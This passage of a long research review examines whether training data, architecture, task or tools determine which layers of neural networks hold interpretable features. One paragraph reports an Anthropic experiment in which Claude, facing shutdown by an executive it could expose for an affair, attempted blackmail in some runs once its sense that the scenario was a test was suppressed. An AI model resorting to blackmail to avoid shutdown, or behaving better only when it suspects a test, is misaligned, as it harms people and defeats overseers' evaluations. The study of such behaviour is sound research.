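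To locate this knowledge, Zhang, Li and Wu reset the fine-tuned weights to their original values, one layer after another, and noted when accuracy fell. Answers to simple questions depended mainly on the middle layers after fine-tuning on direct statements, but on the lowest third of the layers after fine-tuning on indirect statements. Answers to multiple-choice questions depended on the lowest third in both cases.

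The architecture was the same, so the text had changed which layers the model used to answer the same simple question. This is evidence that data can affect location, but weaker evidence that the *level of variation* does. The direct statements already varied in wording, and the two sets also differ in whether the country and its capital stand out as a pair. The diversity hypothesis doesn't explain why facts should move towards the input, even if the indirect texts count as more varied because the colours and the other cities change from passage to passage. The method also locates changes in the weights, and a probe might find the facts most readable in other layers.

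A fact's role in the training text also matters. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on artificial facts and on questions that combine two of them. For example, to answer "Who is the mayor of the city where Ana lives?", the model first has to find Ana's city, then the mayor of that city. The activations reflected the intermediate answer, here the city, by about layer 5, and the later layers then worked out the final answer.

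The models learned every fact, but they could use a fact for the second step of a combined question only if it had appeared in that role during training. If "the mayor of Lima is Ben" had appeared only on its own, the lower layers looked up Ben and the upper layers passed the answer on. In a combined question, the model identifies Lima only after those lower layers have run, so they cannot look up Ben. Consistent with this, a linear formula could predict the last layer's activations from those of layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for combined questions.

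A fact that appears in more roles thus becomes usable in more layers. Rewording the text does not have the same effect. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models trained on reworded and shuffled biographies answered questions about single facts almost perfectly, but did no better than chance on two-step questions about people who had never appeared in such combinations during pretraining.

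Changing the architecture can remove the limitation without any change to the facts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so the network could use the same lookup twice. It then succeeded on all types of combined question. In an ordinary transformer, the data determine whether the upper layers can look up a fact, but only because the upper and lower layers have separate weights.

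### Models trained on ordinary text

A language model already trained on a large part of the web can store one new fact in several layers at once. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, fine-tuned the model OLMo-7b on single statements such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo". The changes in the early layers let the model use the new fact as the first step of an inference, such as that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. The changes in the late layers helped when the new fact was the second step. For example, after learning that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo, the model could connect him with the city that contains a particular temple.

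This seems to conflict with the results from the eight-layer transformers, which could not use a fact for the second step if they had only seen it alone. Web text contains many facts in many roles, so OLMo-7b may have already learned to store facts where later steps can use them, much as the celebrities' biographies helped with other people's. The tests also differ, because Feng and colleagues measured how highly the model ranked the right answer among a set of options, which is easier than producing it.

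Models can also retrieve a new fact at more than one position. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* moved selected weights from a fine-tuned model into the original one and found two retrieval routes, one while the model processes the name and the other at the last word before the answer. Sometimes either route was enough, and sometimes the model needed both. A model may therefore be able to state a fact even if a probe doesn't find it at the name.

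For facts learned in ordinary pretraining, the layer researchers identify depends heavily on what they look for. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) found that 99% of the neurons most closely tied to particular people and things in a 28-layer model were in the first six layers. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) found that a linear readout of facts about the subject of a sentence worked best about three quarters of the way through three models. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) traced how individual facts reach the activations at a name and found that each passes through several layers, with no single layer responsible. None of these results comes from retraining a model on reworded text, so they can't show whether more varied wording would have put the facts in different layers.

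## Can training data explain why abstract concepts sit in the middle layers of language models?

Rewording the biographies of invented people changed whether a language model connected facts with a name, but no one has shown that it changed which layer held them. In language models generally, early layers mostly reflect the form of words, middle layers hold the most abstract content, and the last layers increasingly represent the next word. Models trained on very different mixes of text share this pattern, which suggests that it arises mainly from what the first and last layers have to do.

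### From words to meaning and back

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) gave an early account of such an order in BERT, which learns by filling in missing words from the text on both sides. They used probes to estimate where BERT handles each step of traditional language analysis. Parts of speech came first, followed by sentence structure, the names of people and places, who did what to whom, and finally coreference, such as working out that "she" refers to Anya. This order held only on average, and in individual sentences later layers sometimes revised an early analysis to fit the wider meaning.

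The main objection is that these tasks differ in more than abstractness. Neighbouring words often settle a word's part of speech, whereas "she" may refer to a name much earlier in the text, so the order could reflect how much text each task requires. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021) concerns such hidden factors. In addition, BERT's early layers did not identify parts of speech significantly better than untrained copies did, although this is supposedly the first step.

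Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested each layer of newer models by using its activations as summaries of texts in 32 tasks, which included sorting texts into categories and grouping similar ones. In nearly every task, some earlier layer did better than the last. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. This was true of transformers and of Mamba, which reads text by updating a running state instead of using attention.

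They also measured how strongly each layer compresses its activations, using an entropy that is low when a few independent directions carry most of the variation. Entropy dips sharply in the middle layers of models that predict the next word, but changes less in BERT. Transformers that predict the next piece of an image have the same dip as those that predict words, so Skean and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters more than the kind of data. The contrast with BERT is weaker evidence, because BERT differs from the next-word models in design as well as objective.

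### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

Anthropic's 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* looks for directions in each layer that stand for words the model might say. Its method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the last layer, both at the same token and at later ones:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

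Here h_ℓ,t is the list of activations at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's list at the same token or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. Combining J_ℓ with the model's output step gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Strong activation along the "France" direction means the model is disposed to output "France", now or later, if a suitable context arises.

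These directions have coherent content only from around layer 38, about a third of the way through the network, to around layer 92, shortly before the output. In earlier layers the results are mostly noise, and in later layers they mostly show the next word. In the middle layers, the same concept tends to stay prominent across neighbouring tokens. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, its middle layers contained "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

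Editing the directions changes what the model does. In one test scenario, Claude learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Claude said the scenario was a test in 71% of runs and attempted blackmail in none of 180. After the researchers deleted the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from the middle layers, Claude called the scenario a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

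The directions never explain more than 10% of the variance in the middle layers beyond what random directions explain. According to Anthropic's summary, a model that cannot use them can still produce fluent text and recall simple facts, but loses its higher-order abilities. The middle layers therefore also hold a lot of less abstract material.

The paper acknowledges that the lens might also miss abstract content in early layers. In a test that didn't use the lens, the researchers blended the input vectors for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly as the blend shifted from one country to the other. From about layer 38, they stayed close to those for one country and then switched abruptly to those for the other. This is evidence that a real change starts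 around that depth, but it does not show whether the training text caused it to start there.

*J-space, open models* (Elie, July 2026) applied the lens to open models and found a similar division into early, middle and late blocks. It notes that J is an average over a body of text, so the result depends on the text used. The length of the passages also mattered. With 128-token passages, changing a middle layer of a Qwen model had 56% as much effect 96 tokens later as it had 12 tokens later. With 4,096-token passages, the figure was 26%. In both cases, the effects of early layers faded most slowly and those of late layers fastest. These results deserve little weight, because an AI agent ran the experiments almost autonomously and wrote most of the page, and Elie is not an expert in the field.

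### What varied text would predict

Text from the web varies at every level, in its spelling, vocabulary, grammar, topics and arguments. The diversity hypothesis therefore predicts clean features at every level of abstraction. If the level also determines the layer, these features should be spread through the whole network, with spelling near the start and arguments near the end. That doesn't explain why abstract content is most prominent in the middle layers, while information about the next word is more prominent in later ones.

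There is no common scale for comparing the variety of spellings in web text with the variety of arguments, just as there is none for CoinRun's objects and layouts. So if a defender said that web text varies most at some intermediate level, we couldn't check the claim.

A simpler explanation is that the task determines what the first and last layers hold. The first layer receives little more than the identity of the current token, and the last has to produce a score for every possible next token, so abstract content has to form somewhere between them. Image classifiers have an abstract output, and probes for classes such as "snake" keep improving up to their last layer, even though photographs also vary at many levels. Abstract concepts therefore peak earlier in networks that output words than in networks that output abstract classes.

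This explanation doesn't determine the peak's exact position in the middle layers, so the training data could still move it. To test that, a researcher could train one transformer on a few topics in many wordings and an identical one on many topics in uniform wording, then compare their layers. The closest existing experiments change the mix of languages in the training data.

### More English, less English, none

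Adding a language to the training data brings thousands of new word forms but far fewer new concepts, since "dog", "chien" and "Hund" mean the same thing. Researchers can therefore look for the layers in which a model represents translations similarly.

The mix of languages in the training data affects how middle layers express a concept. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) decoded Llama-2's middle layers directly into words as the model translated the French "fleur" into Chinese. The result was the English "flower", and the Chinese word appeared only at the end. Llama-2's training text was 89% English, according to *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025). By contrast, *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) found almost no English in the middle layers of LLM-jp, a model trained on English and Japanese, when it repeated or completed Japanese text. However, these models differ in more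 than their languages, and finding Japanese instead of English words in the middle layers doesn't show that the concept moved to a different layer.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, controlled the mix themselves. They trained four 12-layer models on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20% and 90% of the text, and the other languages shared the rest equally. Another model had no English and equal amounts of the other four. The researchers then split each model's computation into many rarely active features and scored how evenly each feature responds to the five languages:

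H = −Σ p_l log p_l / log 5,

where p_l is language l's share of the passages that activate the feature. A feature that responds only to Arabic scores 0, one that responds equally to French and German scores 0.43, and one that responds equally to all five languages scores 1.

In every mix, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the output. It peaked in layers 5 and 6 even in the model trained without English. The mix did affect the features, since the overlap between English features and language-specific ones rose from 77% to 84% as the share of English grew. Sharing is strongest in the middle only on average, because in some examples words with the same meaning were already linked in the first layer.

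Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the shared middle is a property of the architecture. Their results only partly support this, because all the models also shared a training objective. The range of diversity was limited too, since even the least balanced model received 2.5% of its text in each of the four smaller languages, and no model was trained on only one language. The study is therefore better evidence against the idea that the balance of languages determines the layer than against the existence claim.

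Harrasse and colleagues also trained four smaller models, each with only four layers, on short stories translated into the same languages. In these models, every layer had a similar score. They suggest that the pattern appears only in models above a certain size, but the stories were also simpler than web text, so either difference could be the cause.

### Translations and second languages

Adding translations to the training data doesn't seem to move the shared layers either. Leino and Tiedemann (2026) trained four 24-layer models on 200 billion tokens each, with four times as much English as Finnish (*On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*). Translated sentence pairs made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the training text. In all four models, the share of neurons that barely distinguish the two languages peaked at close to 60%, in layers 14 and 15.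 The model without translated pairs had slightly more language-specific neurons at most of the thresholds used, but they were still mainly in the first and last few layers.

The exact position of the peak varies between studies. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes earlier work in which the correlation between languages grew until about three quarters of the way through multilingual models. The studies used different measures and different models, so this variation is weak evidence that training data moved the peak.

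In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) instead asked how a second language changes English concepts. They compared 12-layer models trained only on English with models trained on English and one of eight other languages, 40 models in all. After rotating each pair of models into shared coordinates, they measured where 1,000 English concepts fell along 50 contrasts. For example, "wedding dress" might be closer to "red" in one model and to "white" in another.

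The models trained on a second language as well as English differed more from the English-only models than English-only models with different random starts differed from one another, even when both kinds of model had trained on the same amount of English. The extra difference averaged only 0.014 in the input vectors but 0.386 in the layers' activations, and it was largest in the middle layers.

If variation in training data mainly affected layers at its own level, a second language should have changed the early layers most, because it mostly adds new word forms. These results suggest otherwise, but Mukherjee and colleagues tested only English words, so they would miss changes in how early layers process words of the second language. They also measured where two models differ most, which may not be where either model holds a concept most clearly.

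A language's share of the training text also affects how well it connects to shared concepts. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) examined 26 checkpoints from the training of EuroLLM, a model for mainly European languages. They took activations for "mill" from translations between other languages and inserted them while the model was translating the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. If the concept is shared, the model should write "moulin", the French for "mill". Such edits worked from early in training, but their success depended on how much text the model had seen in the language. The edits covered one layer and all later ones, so they show that the model shares concepts between languages, but not which layer first does so.

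### A shift of three layers

Changing the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, changed the layer at which a model matches translations. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) compared four tokenisers with the same vocabulary size, built to cover 419, 20, five and two languages. A tokeniser that covers more languages has less vocabulary for each. English and German sentences first reached an alignment score of 0.90 at layer 13 with 419 languages, layer 12 with 20, layer 11 with five and layer 10 with two.

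A likely reason is that early layers have to put fragmented words back together before later layers can process their meaning. Harrasse and colleagues saw this in Arabic, where their tokeniser often split words into small pieces and the layers up to layer 3 reassembled them. The input format also moved the concept in the synthetic hierarchies, where invariance appeared one layer earlier when each pair of letters had its own input neuron.

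The three-layer shift also depends on the threshold of 0.90. Alignment was high in layers 9 to 15 with both the 419-language and the five-language tokeniser, and most of the improvement was in layers 0 to 8. A modest rise in the whole curve can move the point where it crosses the threshold by several layers.

### Few tasks or many

Text can also vary in the task a model must do to predict it. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied this in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, using artificial sequences instead of language. Each sequence came from a Markov chain, a process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. For example, A might usually be followed by B in one chain and by C in another. They trained two-layer transformers on different numbers of chains and traced how the models predicted the next symbol.

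| Chains in training | How the model predicts after long training | What attention in layer 2 does |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Identifies the chain and recalls its probabilities | Averages over the whole sequence |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Copies patterns from the sequence at first, later recalls memorised chains | Matches at first, later averages |
| More than about 7,000 | Copies patterns from the sequence | Finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol |

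When there are few chains, the average in layer 2 forms a task vector, which represents the chain that produced the sequence:

φ = (1/n) Σ λ(s_{i−1}, s_i).

Here s_{i−1} and s_i are neighbouring symbols, and λ is the list of numbers that the earlier part of the network computes for each pair. Replacing one sequence's task vector with another's made the model predict according to the other chain, so the model uses the task vector. With many chains, attention in layer 1 records which symbol came before each position. Attention in layer 2 then finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and retrieves the symbols that followed them.

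More diversity thus removed a clear representation of the task. Recognising one of 50 memorised chains is like recognising a memorised CoinRun level, whereas the method that replaces it works on chains the model has never seen. The result therefore fits the existence claim if "clean feature" means a general one, but fits poorly if it means any consistent, describable one.

The lower threshold also depends on how fast the model learns each method. Gibson and colleagues made the model learn the matching method more slowly without changing the data or the architecture, and the number of chains needed for that method roughly doubled. Both methods use both layers, so a network this shallow is of little use for testing which layer holds a concept.

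*Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (Meng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained four-block transformers on between one and 16 tasks about whole numbers, such as addition and finding remainders, then probed them for the answers to tasks left out of training. Four blocks allow a rough comparison of depths. Going from one task to 16 raised the R² of probes on the last layer from 0.200 to 0.371. Scores generally rose in the other blocks too, and were usually highest in blocks 2 and 3. Training on more tasks did not clearly change the depth at which the answers were easiest to decode.

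The gain was smaller for tasks about permutations, which are reorderings of a list. R² rose from 0.207 with one task to 0.301 with 16, while an untrained network scored 0.215. The best depth also varied with the property. With 16 tasks, for instance, the number of places where a list steps down was easiest to read after block 4. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so those with more tasks had less training on each, and the comparison may understate the benefit of diversity.

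## How far do architecture, size and measuring tools decide the layer instead?

The strongest evidence that training data are not the only cause comes from InceptionV1, an image network whose last layer went from almost unreadable to almost completely readable while the training photographs stayed the same. Nick Cammarata reports this result in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay of October 2026. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, also co-wrote the CoinRun article that proposed the diversity hypothesis.

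### The same photographs, a readable last layer

Early interpretability researchers used InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, as their standard test case, but they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata has since trained versions with ordinary architectural changes designed to help deep layers learn, keeping the network's size and training data the same. In the last layer of the improved network, 99% to 100% of the neurons were easy to interpret, and he found the rest of the network broadly interpretable too.

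He attributes this to faults in the original design that made the later layers "overflow". When he retrained that design and tracked its least readable neurons, he saw them start with one concept and spread to neighbouring ones. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, gives the example of a neuron that might begin with rapeseed flowers, extend to other yellow things and to round things, and end up responding to broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would think the combination arbitrary.

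Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, both help deep layers learn. Batch normalisation can also change where in a network the learning happens. *Exploring Normalization in Deep Residual Networks with Concatenated Rectified Linear Units* (2017) reports that residual networks with batch normalisation learn features in blocks at every depth, while those without it learn mostly in the later blocks.

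The InceptionV1 result counts against the "if" half of the diversity hypothesis. The photographs were evidently varied enough to produce readable features in the last layer, since they did so in the improved network, and those features were useful for the task. Yet the original network mostly lacked them. So variety and usefulness seem not to be enough unless the network can also learn well at that depth. The result doesn't test the "only if" half, because Cammarata did not train on less varied photographs.

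The result also suggests another explanation for why only one of the CoinRun network's five convolutional layers had clearly readable features. Hilton and colleagues attributed this to the game's few textures and simple rules, but poor learning in the other four layers could have had the same effect. Nobody has retrained the network with changes like Cammarata's to find out.

### Cats, cars or a V shape

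Some of the improvement in InceptionV1 comes from better tools. 雷峰网 reports that people could once understand an estimated 5% or so of last-layer neurons, and that newer tools raise that figure substantially even for the original network. Cammarata writes that the original design still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it, so the architecture must matter too. But the jump from almost none to 99% combines both effects. To separate them, raters would have to score neurons from both versions with the same tools, without knowing which version each neuron came from.

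A change of tool can change what a neuron appears to detect. A famous neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and for years researchers cited it as proof that networks represent unrelated concepts in one neuron. Cammarata now believes that it detects a V shape. Foxes' pointed faces and the jets of water from a fireboat also activate it, and round things such as wheels suppress it. The older visualisations misled researchers because the method searched for the picture that activated the neuron most, and ImageNet has so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in the result.

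This reinterpretation changes the concept's level of abstraction, because a cat's face is an object and a V is a simple shape. The neuron is in the same late layer under either label, so a researcher who mapped levels of abstraction onto layers would have drawn a different map after the change of tools. The training data had also affected the map by filling the visualisations with animals, an effect unrelated to where the network computes anything.

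*Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, an earlier study from 2023, gave much less reason for optimism about modern image networks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel showed people pictures that activate a neuron or channel strongly and others that activate it weakly, then asked which of two new pictures would activate it more. They collected more than 130,000 responses covering 767 such units in nine networks. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made the units easier to predict. None of the networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and the newest ones seemed somewhat harder.

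Size made little difference in either line of work. Cammarata trained his improved network at sizes that differ by a factor of 300 and found it broadly readable at each. The two lines' results conflict for modern designs. 雷峰网 reports that with the new tools, more than 99% of last-layer neurons become readable in designs such as ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional network.

The newer tools may partly explain the conflict. A participant who sees a cat, a car and a fox may not think of a V, and a visualisation that isolates the shape would help. However, one improvement that Cammarata's team relies on is studying what suppresses a neuron as well as what activates it, and participants in the 2023 study already had examples of both. Their test was also stricter in one respect, because they had to predict how a neuron would respond to new pictures, while a researcher who rates a neuron as interpretable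 may only have found a description that sounds right. Until someone repeats the prediction test with the new tools on the same networks, the 2023 result is a good reason to doubt that modern image networks in general are as readable as the improved InceptionV1.

A larger collection of photographs usually contains more variety, but training on one didn't make these networks more readable. This counts somewhat against the existence claim but doesn't refute it. In CoinRun, ratings also stopped rising once the agents had 30,000 levels to learn from, and even the smallest photograph collection may have had enough variety to reach a similar plateau.

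### Ten neurons in place of 480

The main alternative to Cammarata's explanation is superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron because they rarely occur together. If the theory is right, shrinking a network should make each neuron respond to more unrelated concepts. In Cammarata's networks, shrinking made neurons respond to broader concepts instead. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds.

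He also tried this on layer 3b of InceptionV1. According to 雷峰网, the team cut the layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors that had each covered curves at a different angle, and two others covered various kinds of circle.

Size therefore affects how finely a layer divides a concept. A researcher might find a neuron that responds only to vans in a large network but not in a small one trained on the same vans. The diversity hypothesis might then lead the researcher to conclude wrongly that the small network's data lacked variety. The experiment would provide better evidence about location if it had also covered the neighbouring layers, because the detectors for particular angles could have moved to 3a or to the layer after 3b when 3b lacked the capacity for them.

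### How many neurons does a language model need?

Cammarata extends his argument to language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, his team estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, and the two sides can mean different things. The estimates allow for offshoots from a neuron's original job. For example, one neuron that began by detecting "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Whether such a neuron counts as a clean feature depends on how loosely one defines a concept, and Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages change with the definition.

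The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more quantitative evidence for the claim. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The feedforward part of each layer consists of many groups of neurons called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. For every token, Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%.

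They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to tell passages where the neuron fires from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- A simulation based on the description replaced the neuron's strong activations and repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
- The agents wrote passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of text.

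The first test is fairly easy, because random text usually differs in topic from the passages that activate a neuron most strongly. The simulation is a harder test, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues argue that these matter most, since neurons exert most of their influence in the top and bottom 3% of their range. They also accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

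*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply published by inneratom-ai on 28 November 2026, repeats the pruning test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it finds how many neurons must stay active on each token to keep loss from rising more than 2.9%. In the four families of dense models, which have no router, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

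| Family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000 → 286,000 | **20.5 times** |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000 → 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000 → 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000 → 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Multiplying 36 by 21.5/37.9 gives about 20, which matches the measured increase. Both sides are therefore describing a real trend. A larger model uses its neurons more selectively, but someone tracing how it processes one token still has more of them to read.

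In the reply, inneratom-ai also questions how selective the neurons in Tigges and colleagues' model are. Tigges and colleagues had left one always-active expert out of the pruning. Once inneratom-ai counted it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them. Grouping the tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens.

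Neither the pruning nor the count directly measures readability. A model that needs 286,000 neurons per token might have a clearer description for each one than a model that needs 14,000. The count does give some evidence about location. When inneratom-ai compared two mixture-of-experts models from the Granite family, the larger one needed more neurons mainly because it has more layers, so its computation for a single token is spread over more places.

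Other researchers don't share the essay's broader optimism. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but no major change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton, Cammarata's co-author on the CoinRun article, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the leading models. Cammarata himself says how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

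### The choice of test text

A neuron's description also depends on the text that researchers use to study it. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises this objection to the two Goodfire publications. The purpose of interpretability, on this view, is to anticipate what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so a description that fits ordinary documents proves little. The post suggests several harder kinds of text:

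- invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- random words strung together
- rare tokens that make models behave oddly
- system prompts and the documents that developers use to shape a model's character
- prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards

The objection is sound, and CoinRun is a precedent. The coin feature looked clean on levels where the coin always lay beside the final wall, but became doubtful once other researchers moved the coin. Test text can also affect which layer seems best, as corrupted photographs did for vision transformers. If a study finds a concept at layer 20 with news articles and at layer 14 with random words, the result depends on the text as well as the model. When two models are tested on the same text, a difference in text can't explain why their layers differ, but another kind of text might still reverse the comparison.

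### A concept that stays in the stream

In a plain network, each layer replaces the previous layer's activations with new ones. A concept survives only if every later layer passes it on. Residual connections remove this requirement. If h_ℓ stands for the activations after layer ℓ and F_ℓ for what that layer computes, then

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + F_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}),

and after L layers

h_L = h_0 + F_1(h_0) + F_2(h_1) + … + F_L(h_{L−1}).

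The running total h is called the residual stream. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, and several layers can add to the same concept. The table uses invented numbers to trace the direction for "dog" through a six-layer network.

| Layer | Amount the layer adds | Total after the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | **0.5** | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
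| 5 | 0.2 | **1.1** |
| 6 | −0.1 | 1.0 |

Layer 3 adds the most, but the total is highest after layer 5, and a probe could probably detect the concept anywhere from layer 3 onwards. The question of which layer holds "dog" therefore has no single answer. It would be easier to answer in a network without residual connections, where the concept would disappear after layer 3 unless layer 4 computed it again. The CoinRun network has no residual connections and few convolutional layers, which may partly explain why its object features were concentrated in layer 2b.

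In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers of a language model. A neuron in the feedforward part of a layer adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. The researchers used the J-lens to read which words this list promotes. They also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers.

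Judging neurons by what they output, rather than by what activates them, changes which ones appear to represent a single concept. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to the output both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in a biblical passage about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron would seem to mix two unrelated subjects. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer across their samples.

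If "John" has nearly the same direction in layer 12 as in layer 28, then most of the network can use that direction for the concept. Neurons in many layers can write to it, and later layers can read it regardless of which layer wrote it. Shone and Dunlap's work on facts supports this, since making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to that fact.

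The layer where a network *computes* a concept still matters. A neuron in layer 28 can add "John" only if earlier layers have already established that the passage concerns the tool or the Gospel. The location claim therefore makes more sense if it refers to the layer that first writes a concept rather than the layer that holds it. A peak in probe accuracy may not identify that first layer, since accuracy also depends on what else the residual stream contains at that depth.

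Evidence from a wider set of models suggests that concepts usually form in more than one region of a network. Henry (2026), in *Causally Active, Not Decorative*, a post on a personal research blog, traced 17 concepts, such as negation and deception, through transformers from eight families and found this pattern in 76.3% of the combinations of concept and model. In 304 of 442 combinations, deleting a concept just after its direction had stopped changing did more damage than deleting it at the layer where it stood out most. In GPT-2-XL, for example, deleting negation at the layer where it stood out most left 59% of the separation between negated and ordinary statements, while deleting it one layer later left 31%.

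The later edit did better in 73.7% of combinations for models with standard attention, 63.9% for those whose attention heads share some components, and 44.1% for Gemma models. Henry reports that Gemma fixes its concepts at its last layer of global attention, which can draw on the whole text. This pattern looks like an effect of architecture, but the evidence isn't conclusive because Gemma's training data also differ from those of other model families.

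### Neurons, directions and components

The same layer can seem more or less readable depending on the units researchers use to study it. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that AlexNet's neurons explain the network less well than its principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. AlexNet is an older design, so the contrast fits Cammarata's view that newer designs have cleaner neurons, but it could equally come from the difference between images and text or between the two measures.

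Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests how a network could have readable neurons but tangled activations. A list of numbers can hold more concepts than it has entries if the concepts' directions are almost at right angles to each other. Linsefors expects transformers to do this in the residual stream, where the need to save space is greater, but not in the feedforward neurons, because doing it everywhere would create too much interference. If so, one researcher could correctly call layer 20 clean after reading its neurons, and another could correctly call it tangled after reading the residual stream.

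A linear probe cannot detect this distinction. Rotating a layer's activations mixes every neuron with the others and can leave none of them readable, but a probe retrained on the rotated activations reaches the same accuracy. A study using probes could therefore find a concept at the same depth in two networks and miss that only one of them has a neuron for it.

Comparisons between networks also need to account for rotation. Henry (2026), in *The Weights Already Know*, trained 1,569 plain networks without residual connections. When two copies were trained on the same task from different random starts, their directions overlapped no more than chance. After a rotation aligned the two copies, the overlap in the early layers rose to 0.99. The copies had learned nearly the same thing in the same layers but represented it along different directions.

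Henry checked 240 of these trained networks, and in every one the first layer had exactly C − 1 significant dimensions, where C is the number of classes the network had to separate. This is the smallest number that can hold the centres of C groups, just as two points need only a line and three need a plane. The number of classes therefore shaped the first layer, although class labels are usually thought to affect mainly the last layers. But adding a class also adds a group of inputs, so this result doesn't separate the effect of the task from that of the data any better than the experiments with extra ImageNet classes did.

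### Which explanation fits which observation

Data, architecture, task and tools each explain some observations that the others handle badly.

| Observation | Best explanation | Why the others fit less well |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agents have more readable features after training on more levels | Data | Network, task and rating method stayed the same |
| Facts become readable at a person's name after reworded and shuffled training text | Data | Same network, same facts, same probe; but the facts moved between words, not layers |
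| InceptionV1's last layer becomes readable with the same photographs | Architecture, helped by tools | Data, task and size stayed the same |
| Plans in Sokoban are clearest at different relative depths in different networks | Architecture | The game stayed the same |
| Networks keep colour, shape or viewpoint near the output according to what they must name | Task | The pictures varied equally in every attribute |
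| Language models hold abstract content in the middle, whatever their mix of languages | Task, perhaps with architecture | Changing the mix barely moved the peak |
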